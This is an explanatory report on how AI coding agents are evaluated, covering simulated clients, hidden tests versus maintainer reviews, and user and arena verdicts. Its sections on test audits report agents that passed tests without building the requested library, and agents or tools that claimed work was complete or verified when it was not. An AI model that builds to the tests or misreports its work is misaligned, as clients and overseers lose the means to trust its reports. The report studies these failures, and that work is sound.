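The missing 35 points are a penalty for failing to guess what the user would want next, which is often impossible. Feng and colleagues examined 147 groups of later requirements and concluded that an agent could have foreseen 16 of them precisely enough to build them early at little risk. Another 85 depended on information the agent couldn't have had. Agents had already built the foreseeable requirements in 24.6% of cases, but had built those that depended on new information in only 1 of 956 cases. The number of corrections per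 task is a simpler measure without that penalty, and it ranges from 1.87 for Kimi K3 to 4.03 for Hy3.

Other researchers measure effort in sessions that real users recorded. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 such sessions and let a simulated user respond to new agents. They count how often it has to correct the agent, giving less weight to gentle nudges. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, instead adjust the share of goals met, s, by the number of messages:

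adjusted success = s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1).

n_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent to the new agent. If the real user sent five messages, a new agent that meets 80% of the goals after two messages scores 0.8 × 6/3 = 1.6, while one that needs eleven messages to meet 80% scores 0.8 × 6/12 = 0.4.

A reply to the agent's question also counts as a message, so this formula scores an agent that asks three sensible questions lower than one that guesses right. SWE-Clar doesn't penalize questions, so an agent tuned to do well on it might ask far more than a busy client would tolerate. Neither approach measures how much work a message takes. The manager can type "the email has the wrong time" in five seconds, but she may have spent half an hour finding the error.

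### How real is a simulated client?

A simulated client makes mistakes even when it has the complete requirements. In SWE-Clar, a supervisor sent back 561 of the client's 4,418 replies for revision. About 300 of those drafts were wrong, and 58 of the 561 final replies were still wrong. Without the supervisor, agents would have failed some tasks because the client misinformed them.

Researchers have compared simulated users with people mainly in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were politer and tended to give names, order numbers and dates straight away. Short messages made up 29% of those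 people wrote, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as the customer.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that simulated the customer could move an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated success rates could also be too low or too high compared with results from real people. On tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants, while on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks would be expected from repeating any task that had just failed five times.

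Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding, and SWE-Clar's rule against volunteering information removes one of the main differences they found. But a larger difference remains because SWE-Clar's client can answer every question. When the agent asks how another program will call the software, the client can supply the exact field names, default values and error formats. The clinic's manager doesn't know what her page should do with malformed data, and would probably tell the agent to do whatever is normal.

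She will also learn what she wants by using the page. After a week, the receptionist may report that half the patients still book by phone, so staff need a way to enter bookings. Conversations on Upwork suggest that late requirements are common. Of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request, an average of 69.2% came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and nearly a third came up later. The timing alone doesn't show whether clients had just discovered these needs or had forgotten to mention them.

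SWE-WhatIf comes closest to simulating such a client. A model infers from each of 89 recorded sessions what the user wanted and what prompted each wish, such as a failed test or something the agent had explained. The simulated user then raises a wish with a new agent only if the same kind of situation arises. The simulated user in SWE-Together also waits for the right moment, but it can only choose from the recorded user's messages. When a new agent worked differently from the recorded one, this simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. At least one such passive turn occurred in 96.1% of SWE-Together's sessions, compared with 5.6% of SWE-WhatIf's.

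The more flexible simulator makes other mistakes. In 52.2% of its sessions it asked for extra work the real user never requested, and in 33.1% it asked for something too early. Kim and colleagues also compared an agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to with one that avoided them. The second agent did better in 66.3% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. With SWE-Together's simulator the figure was 55.6%, and the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance.

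A recording also contains only the requests the user made in response to one agent's work. If a new agent gave the manager a calendar instead of a list, she might want to drag an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, but nothing in the old session would lead a simulated manager to ask for that.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For software, the choice of people and tasks would matter a great deal. The participants in both customer-service studies followed written instructions that told them what to want, so they too knew the requirements in advance. To observe needs that emerge through use, evaluators would have to let people use the software in their own work and keep asking for changes.

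## What do audits and expert reviews find in code that passed its tests?

A reviewer can check things that tests often don't measure, such as whether the code has the form the client asked for or whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Two studies from 2026 applied such checks to code that had mostly passed its tests. Microsoft researchers traced which parts of the delivered code made the tests pass. METR had maintainers of open-source projects review AI-written patches without telling them who had written the patches.

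### A library that its own demo didn't use

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two coding agents rebuild a data table, an on-screen table whose rows users can sort and select. The original uses React, a toolkit for building web pages, and the agents had to use Angular, another such toolkit. The task asked for a library, meaning components that other developers can use in their own programs, and explicitly ruled out one big demo. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

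The original program served as the specification, so whatever it did counted as correct. The researchers scored the results with 222 hidden tests, all of which the original passed. A library does nothing visible on its own, so each test opened a demo application in a browser and operated the table there.

Each agent attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

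- Without access to the tests, the agent had to compare its work with the original and stop when it thought the library was complete and correct.
- With access and a warning, the agent could run the tests whenever it liked. It saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The instructions told it to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal.
- With access but no warning, the agent could finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

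| Condition | Tests passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs with an unused or missing library part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

The last column comes from an audit of four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. For each function, the researchers checked whether the demo called the library or used its own code. The 12 runs with access to the tests give 48 cases. The demo used the library in 28 of them. In another 12, the library contained working code that the demo never called, and in the other 8, the library had no working code for the function.

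To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced the code for individual library functions with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. One Claude run and one GPT-5.5 run had both passed all 29 resizing tests. Disabling the library's resizing code made 12 of the 29 fail in the Claude run and none in the GPT-5.5 run, whose demo had been resizing the columns itself. Disabling any of the 12 unused functions left the score unchanged.

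Suppose a chain of clinics asked for a booking calendar that every branch could add to its own website, and the agent built the calendar into a single web page. The page would work for patients at the first branch, but the second branch would have nothing to install. This is an evaluation gap, because the task stated the requirement but the tests didn't check it. The key-value store that recalculated its values had exploited predictable test data, whereas here the tests checked real behaviour, and any correct library with a suitable demo would have passed.

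The agents' final messages would not have alerted a client. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented standalone table components with sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library.

The agents without access delivered real libraries, but between 33 and 74 of the 222 tested behaviours didn't work. They had checked their code with unit tests, which don't show how a table responds to a mouse and keyboard. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided the unit tests were enough.

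One GPT-5.5 run suggests that access to the tests alone doesn't cause the problem. The agent could have run them but never did, and it delivered a real library that passed 161 tests.

### How far the Microsoft result goes

The experiment covers one task, two agents and three runs per condition. Ma and colleagues conclude only that agents can fail in this way, and leave open how often. GPT-5.5 left library parts unused or missing in five of its six runs with access, and Claude did so in two of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

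The conditions also differed in more than access to the tests. Agents with access received a copy of the original's demo pages and needed their own demo before the tests could run. Agents without access delivered no demo that the tests could use, so they had less opportunity to put behaviour in the demo that belonged in the library. The researchers built demos for those six libraries by hand. An early version of one supplied some keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and correcting it lowered the score from 170 to 148.

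The zero in the first row of the table may also be slightly too low. One of Claude's libraries had no code for moving around with the arrow keys. That seems to count as a missing part under the audit's definition, but the results list the library as sound.

*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a test that checked only whether three pieces of text appeared on a page. The agent built a static page with those texts and no working features, although the original was an interactive application for managing records.

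### A check that passed for the wrong reason

The same question, which code earned the pass, also applies to a single test. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, studied repairs by two small open models, including one to Django's code for printing messages from commands. Programs often hold back output and send it in batches, and a call to `flush()` is supposed to send it immediately. In this part of Django, `flush()` did nothing. The official test for the repair works roughly like this:

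```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The last line checks whether anything has flushed the real output. Qwen3-Coder left `flush()` broken and made `write()` flush every time instead. The two writes therefore satisfied the check, and the patch passed. Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record just before the call that matters:

```python
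out.write("Working...")
underlying_flush.reset_mock()
out.flush()
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Qwen's patch fails this version, while Django's official repair and a patch by the other model, Devstral Small 2, pass it. Qwen's patch also crashes on output objects that can write but not flush, which worked before the patch. The official test is so loosely connected to the request that Django's repair still passes when the test's second line is deleted, probably because Python flushes the output when it discards the object.

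Sometimes a check produces no result. In another Django task, Devstral's edit broke a function that the test program needs. Neither requested set of tests ran, but Devstral still reported the problem as fixed.

A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. Gao gave two models records of test runs and asked them what had happened and what the result proved. All 122 of their verdicts were right, but 16 answers misstated the facts and 11 others claimed more than the test had shown. A client who relies on an agent's report would have to check the explanation as well as the verdict.

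Gao chose these cases to explain particular failures, so they don't show how common such failures are. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a rough indication of that for other agents. Of 300 failed submissions, 184 had ended with a passing test run and a claim of success. In 93 of the 184, that last run was the project's own test suite, which a careful developer would also have run. In at least 43 of the 300, the agent's output had named a test that the submission later failed in grading, and its last mention of that test still reported a failure. When a project grows in stages, agents' own tests are also limited evidence of correctness. *FeatureArc* (2026) found that only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

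### What maintainers accepted

In its first comparison of tests with human review, *Research Update* (August 2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none ready to merge, not even the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do the main job properly.

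The staff estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that a typical task had taken its original developer. These were rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects, and only four patches had passed.

In a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four actual maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The main results cover 95 tasks.

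The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, with two exceptions. The usual automatic checks weren't available for such old versions of the projects, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. Because nobody had asked the agents to write proper tests, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the agents.

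### Adjusting for disagreement among reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their past decisions. METR measured this by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, or about 32, so it would be unfair to expect 100% from an AI model. METR therefore divides the two acceptance rates:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted.

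If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%, which means they accept its patches half as often as human patches that had already been merged. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

After the adjustment, the models' test scores still averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together these figures imply that about 58% of all patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, but on these averages the adjusted share is closer to four in ten.

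The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate of 43% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch without a strong reason as a good human one. But they may have accepted some of the human patches more readily because they recognised them from their own projects.

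Fussiness about small details doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to something the maintainer would merge, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. Counting every patch that reached 80% as a success still left a gap of 23.8 points before any adjustment.

The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Better instructions or one round of feedback might have fixed many of the rejected ones. The study also covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and one way of running the agents.

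### Which rejections concern the request?

Maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was too wordy or didn't follow the project's standards. According to The Decoder, many rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style. The reasons varied by model. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

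Only the functional failures are clearly failures to do what the user asked. Wang and colleagues earlier estimated that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, and Yu and colleagues estimated about 20%. If the same were true here, wrong patches would account for 6 to 11 points of the 24-point gap. The agents and methods differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the gap comes from damage to other code and the quality of the new code.

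Someone who wants working software but will never touch the code can ignore much of the criticism about style. The clinic's manager would care whether an agent broke the confirmation emails while adding Saturday appointments, but not how it named its variables. A company that has to maintain the page for years has more reason to care about both.

The line between the request and house style isn't always clear. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that asks the model to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning message a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

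The benchmark rejects this solution even though it behaves correctly. The task required using the function for every warning, so Opus arguably didn't quite do what it was told, though this could also be seen as a matter of style.

### Few false rejections, or many faulty tests?

METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. Only one issue had a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. OpenAI, by contrast, found serious faults in most of the tasks it audited in the same benchmark. These results don't contradict each other, because METR and OpenAI used different samples and examined different questions.

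OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. METR didn't choose its 31 patches at random; they came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. All of METR's patches came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, while the benchmark's best-known faulty tests come from pylint, SymPy and Django.

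OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task's tests or description could make a correct solution fail. A task can have this fault even if no agent has written a correct solution. METR counted an error only if a patch that failed the tests was good enough to merge, so it would not count a patch that solved the problem in untidy code but failed an unfair test. This exclusion matters because the maintainers accepted only about 39% of the patches that had passed.

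Both findings can therefore hold for the same benchmark. Its scores understate how often agents solve the problem, because some tests reject working solutions, but overstate how often a project would merge the patches, because many that pass need more work. METR's small sample is weak evidence that false rejections are rare. If they are common among patches that maintainers would have merged, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

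### Do newer models write code that maintainers would accept?

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Acceptance rates had been rising, but apparently 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers the evidence for this difference weak, and the difference largely disappears when only the best models of their time are compared.

FrontierCode, from June 2026, is the closest follow-up with newer models, although it isn't a repeat of the study. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it, which Lu and colleagues call blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that meets them all gets a weighted score that also covers lesser points such as readability. Tests and AI judges apply the maintainers' criteria, so nobody has to review each new patch.

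Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Because each set contains the next, these scores imply roughly 87% on the easiest 50. Whether a model writes mergeable code therefore depends heavily on the tasks. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't check how reasonable the criteria are.

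Cognition has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives a score of zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions online, and the public leaderboard now shows version 2.0. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench shows a similar pattern for still newer models. Claude Opus 5.5's "tasteful" solve rate is more than 20 points below its basic solve rate. METR found a gap of about the same size, though with different tasks and standards.

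### Expert approval as a measure

METR had good reason to hide who wrote each patch, because reviewers may judge AI-written code more harshly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept human-written and AI-written changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. Even for added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. Some of this caution may be sensible, because a human author can explain the code and is responsible for it later. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers wanted clear human accountability for AI-written changes, but their technical reasons for stopping a review were largely the same as for human work.

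Counting how many AI-written patches real projects merge takes less effort than a study like METR's, but the count depends on each project's attitude to AI as well as the quality of the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. The maintainers had closed most of them without comment, and for some the only reason they gave was that the change looked AI-generated. Evaluators can learn little from such rejections about whether the code did what somebody wanted.

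Maintainers also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Many of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show an improvement. FrontierCode checks for this problem by running the agent's new tests on the code from before the change and requiring them to fail.

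## How do end users' verdicts compare with automated checks?

Unlike maintainers, who judge a patch by reading it, the clinic's manager will never read the code of her booking page, so she has to judge it by using it. She knows better than anyone whether the page suits the way her clinic works, but she can't easily tell what the database does when two patients book the same slot at once. Researchers have collected many verdicts on AI-generated software from people who tried it, but few of those people needed the software.

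### Who counts as a user?

"User feedback" can mean at least four kinds of evidence, which come from different people.

| Evidence | What the person does | Who usually judges |
|---|---|---|
| Walking through use cases | Tries each thing the software should allow, such as cancelling a booking, and records whether it works | The client, a tester or, in research, often the researchers themselves |
| Choosing between two applications | Tries two programs built from the same request and picks the better one | Visitors to a public website, or annotators |
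| Informal trial | Gives an AI model a few tasks from their own work and forms an impression | Someone choosing a model, usually with a technical background |
| Continued real use | Relies on the software for its purpose over days or months | The person who needed it, and their colleagues or customers |

Votes on public websites are by far the easiest user verdicts to collect, and the voter usually writes the request but may not need the result. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where anyone can ask two anonymous models for a program and vote on the results. Visitors got free access to the models in return, and the team also recruited 15 volunteer experts and asked them to vary their requests. One request was for a picture of a watery rose at night. The requester could judge which rose looked better, but a bad result would not have caused anyone serious trouble.

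### How votes become ratings

BigCodeArena runs two models' programs and shows them side by side, and the voter can try them or edit the code. Neither result appears until both are ready, so that a faster model doesn't gain an advantage. The voter then chooses A, B, "tie" or "both bad", and only afterwards learns which models wrote the programs. In five months the site recorded 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues based their ranking on 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which the code had run.

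No voter sees every model, so the site needs a way to combine votes on different pairs. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a rating rᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ).

Suppose people compare booking pages by agents A and B 100 times and prefer A's page 75 times. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's rating is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. B's page then beats C's in 60 of 100 votes. The odds are 1.5 to 1, which puts B ahead of C by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If C's rating is 0, A's is about 1.50, and the model predicts the result of a contest that nobody has held:

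P(A beats C) = e^1.50 / (e^1.50 + e^0) ≈ 4.5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.82.

If people then compared A with C and preferred A only 60 times out of 100, no three ratings would fit all the results. The fitted ratings would be the ones that make the observed votes most likely. Leaderboards often convert the ratings to the Elo scale used in chess, on which A would lead B by about 191 points.

Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every win probability unchanged. A leaderboard can therefore show that people prefer A's pages without showing that the pages work. BigCodeArena's ranking also counts a "both bad" vote as a tie. If neither page sends a confirmation email and the voter rejects both, the ratings change as they would if both pages were perfect and the voter called a tie.

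### How closely do automated scores follow votes?

Tests alone predict people's preferences poorly. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that model rankings on Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two suggested pieces of code, correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular test-based benchmarks. The researchers suspected that people also care whether a model follows instructions about how to write the code.

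To measure how well models follow instructions when writing code, researchers collected 30 instructions that a program can check automatically, such as keeping every line under 80 characters or giving each function no more than three branches. They added five of these to each of 1,140 everyday programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, and tested 31 models. No model followed all five instructions on more than 46.75% of the everyday tasks or 40.95% of the contest problems.

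Zhong and colleagues then compared the models' scores with their coding ratings on LMArena, a public voting site. The study first appeared as Vibe Checker, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "Vibe Checker" aims to rate AI code by human standards* reports that the comparison drew on more than 800,000 human ratings. A score that combined correctness with instruction-following matched the ratings better than either part alone. Instruction-following most distinguished the advanced models from one another in everyday programming, while correctness mattered more for contest problems.

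The evidence is weaker than the 800,000 ratings suggest, because they are combined into one rating per model, which leaves at most 31 data points for the comparison. The voters had also asked their own questions and had not requested these 30 rules. A model that follows formatting instructions carefully may be careful in general, and voters may have liked it for some reason other than formatting. The result is also of little use for predicting the verdict of the clinic's manager, who never sees how long the lines of code are.

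Other groups have tried to predict people's votes on software with visual output. For *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a team at Tencent collected 1,825 requests for small web applications, games and graphics. An AI judge scores each result using the code, a checklist and three screenshots taken before, during and after a scripted interaction. The resulting model rankings were 94.4% consistent with those of WebDev Arena, a public voting site for web applications, compared with 69.4% for an older benchmark, WebBench.

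The 94.4% figure measures how many places each model moves between the two rankings, not how many votes the judge agreed with. With five models, the moves can add up to at most 12 places. If two neighbours swap, the moves add up to 2 places and the consistency is 83%. A random order would score about 33% on average.

An automated score can rank agents exactly as users do and still differ from many individual verdicts. Suppose people prefer agent A's page to agent B's in 60% of votes. A score that always rates A's page higher will put the two agents in the right order but differ from 40% of the votes.

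Comparisons on individual applications are therefore more informative. The Tencent team had several front-end engineers rate six models' answers to 280 requests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, *ArtifactsBench* ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the engineers up to 90.95% of the time. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark from another Tencent group. An AI agent explores each application while the benchmark tracks which parts of the code have run. AI judges then score the application's appearance, its usability and how many of its acceptance criteria it meets. People preferred the higher-scoring application in 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%).

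| Automated score | Compared with | What has to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI judge in Zhuo and colleagues' study | 4,731 public votes | Each vote (A, B or neither) | 66.2% |
| *ArtifactsBench* | Engineers' ratings on 280 requests | The better answer in each pair | Up to 90.95% |
| *ArtifactsBench* | WebDev Arena | The order of the models | 94.4% |
| WebCraftBench | Reviewed votes on 197 pairs | The better application in each pair | 85.3% |
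| WebCraftBench | Code Arena, another voting site | The order of 17 models | Rank correlation 0.89 |

The first row's figure is probably much lower for several reasons. Those judges had three options, so guessing would be right less often, and they saw at most a screenshot of the program, whereas the voters could use it. The human votes were also noisier than the Tencent engineers' verdict, which was the median of several ratings, and the votes on the 197 pairs, which six annotators reviewed, correcting any they considered careless. The 85.3% therefore measures agreement with the corrected votes, not with the people who originally voted.

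### The Sudoku game that crashed

Most of the differences between WebCraftBench's choices and people's choices occurred in pairs of applications with nearly equal scores. The benchmark matched the human choice in 73.8% of those pairs, and in 49 of the 50 pairs with the widest score gaps.

In the remaining pair, both applications were Sudoku games. The person chose the one with a polished page, which crashed when the player started the game. The benchmark chose the other, which looked sparse but worked. Liu and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the vote how the person weighed looks against function. The voter may not have started the game, or may have judged the pages as designs. Annotators had reviewed this vote along with the others, so it was probably not a careless click.

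If the request was for a playable game, the voter's verdict is a false acceptance. But the voter was asked which application was better, and a Bradley–Terry rating cannot record that one of them did not do the one thing it was meant to do.

Appearance may decide more votes as models improve, because when two pages both seem to work, the obvious thing left to compare is how they look. According to the AI judge, the 17 models met between 87% and 98% of the functional criteria on average, while their appearance scores ranged from 32 to 59 out of 100. WebCraftBench gives appearance as much weight as all the acceptance criteria together, which helps it predict votes but makes its total score a poor measure of whether an application does what the user asked.

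### What users notice and what tests catch

A programmer who writes for the technical publisher O'Reilly asked Claude Code for a small application that would tell him when to leave home for the bus. Claude Code built it in about two minutes. The application read the transit agency's data correctly, allowed for the walk to the stop and predicted the bus's arrival exactly. But when he got to the stop, the bus was going towards Manhattan, and he wanted to go deeper into Brooklyn. The application had used the identifier of the stop for Manhattan-bound buses.

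An agent testing this program would probably have used the same stop identifier in its tests, so the tests would have passed. The programmer noticed the fault on his first trip because he knew where he was going. He thinks one sentence naming his destination would have prevented it. This is a requirement gap, and ordinary use is good at exposing such gaps because users know what they intended, even where the requirements left it out.

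Users also notice steps that are missing or awkward. In an early experiment, a program for identifying iris flowers met the written requirement that the user can view the result, but it displayed the species as a number. It also had a single input box and no hint about which four measurements to enter. Users would quickly object to these problems, but a test that checks for a result on the screen would pass.

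Other faults are almost impossible to find by clicking around. The page may give two patients the same slot only if they book within the same second, which a manager trying the page alone can't reproduce. A test can send both bookings at once. The manager would also have no particular reason to open the address of the daily list without logging in.

Tests are especially useful after a change, since few people repeat everything they tried before. A user who asks for tidier code could easily get a program that looks better but is less likely to work. Zhong and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini solved 52.3% of the everyday tasks when given only the task, but about 47.3% when the prompt also included five instructions about style and structure. For the average model, the relative loss was 5.76% with all five instructions in one prompt and 9.31% when they came one at a time as edits to a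 finished program.

User verdicts and automated checks can also inform each other. The O'Reilly writer built a tool that derives requirements from a project's documents and discussions, and tried it on Gson, a widely used Google library for reading JSON data. Users had complained for years about how Gson handled empty values. The tool derived a requirement from those complaints, found that Gson silently accepted a duplicate entry when the first value was empty, and wrote a test that failed. Google merged the fix. Thousands of existing tests had missed the fault, and users hadn't reported this particular case.

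### A teacher tests her own application

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) reports the results of testing an application for managing school trips, which Google AI Studio built in about seven minutes. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no software development background, wanted the application and wrote most of the detailed request in Romanian. Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, added four technical points.

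The application broke some rules the teacher had stated. It was supposed to reject pupils born before 2013 or younger than six, but it did so only when she picked a date from the calendar. It accepted any date she typed, including one in the future. Two queries also showed their column headings one place to the left of the data. Other faults concerned things she hadn't written down. Lists appeared in no particular order, and some reports didn't distinguish between two schools with the same name in different towns. The application also allowed a class from 2025 to have a trip dated in the year 1.

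In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) sent Google AI Studio a long list of corrections, retested the result and repeated the process. They count more than 56 hours of human work over four rounds, compared with 3 hours and 19 minutes for the tool. After the first corrections, the tool described everything as "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". In the retest, the software still accepted a birth date in the year 1, left out most of the totals they had requested and produced backup files that Microsoft Access could not open.

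The teacher's own tests didn't cover the most dangerous fault. The computer scientist exported the database and found that every link between tables was set to delete related records automatically, which nobody had asked for. Deleting one county would also have deleted its towns, schools, classes and trips, with hundreds of records in seven other tables. A short automated test could have revealed this by deleting a county from a copy of the database and counting the remaining schools.

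The fourth round, which took more than 20 hours, turned up no new faults, and the teacher gave the application to her colleagues. Mancas and Mancas conclude that people who aren't developers can obtain a "bug-free" application in this way, but the evidence shows only that two people stopped finding faults, and they let a few shortcomings pass because the colleagues were waiting. The teacher did about 80% of the testing, but she was already a skilled user of database applications and had an expert beside her, and few small clinics have such an expert or 56 hours to spare.

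### Validation after the tests have passed

AISD, a research prototype from January 2024, made this kind of user testing a fixed step in development. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Experimenting a New Programming Practice with LLMs*, describe how it works:

1. A language model turns a short request into a list of use cases, and the user corrects them.
2. The model designs and writes the program.
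3. AISD runs unit tests that the model has written, checks that the program starts, and asks the model to repair any errors.
4. The user tries each use case. If one fails, the user either reports the error or rewrites the use case in more detail, and the process repeats.

The iris program came from this study. It had gone through the automated tests before a person saw the mysterious number.

Zhang and colleagues tried AISD on 72 small projects with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. People made an average of 3.5 corrections per project, and the finished programs passed 75.2% of the reference use cases on average. Without human involvement, the programs passed only 24.1%, even though the automated tests were still in place and the researchers kept the best of five attempts at each project. Nearly half of the projects (47.2%) passed no use cases under those conditions.

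The automated tests were clearly a poor substitute for a person here, but they were weak tests, because the same model wrote the code and its unit tests, and the system test only checked whether the program started. The comparison also combines two kinds of human help, since people corrected the use cases before any code was written and tested the program afterwards.

The researchers also seem to have played the users, and they decided at the end which use cases had passed. They knew what each program was supposed to do. A real client might have overlooked faults that they caught, or rejected a program that passed every reference use case. The study therefore shows that feedback from an informed person improved the software, but not how often a user's verdict would match a test result on the same finished program.

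### How reliable are users' verdicts?

Many people who write software by prompting barely check the code. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers who work this way. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, including its weaknesses. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Earlier studies cited by Fawzy and colleagues also found that people without training tend to assume a program is correct if it runs.

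A survey about checking code may be a little unfair to non-developers, who could still test the finished program thoroughly, as the teacher did. But non-developers also reported more difficulty understanding the code when something went wrong.

People's standards change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models that had not changed during that time. For the same pair, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

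Voters' rising standards can lead to more "both bad" votes without affecting the ranking. Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and will accept anything above 5.5. She votes for the first answer. A year later she has seen better ones and accepts nothing below 6.5, so she votes "both bad", although she would still put the two answers in the same order. In the 2024 data, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change.

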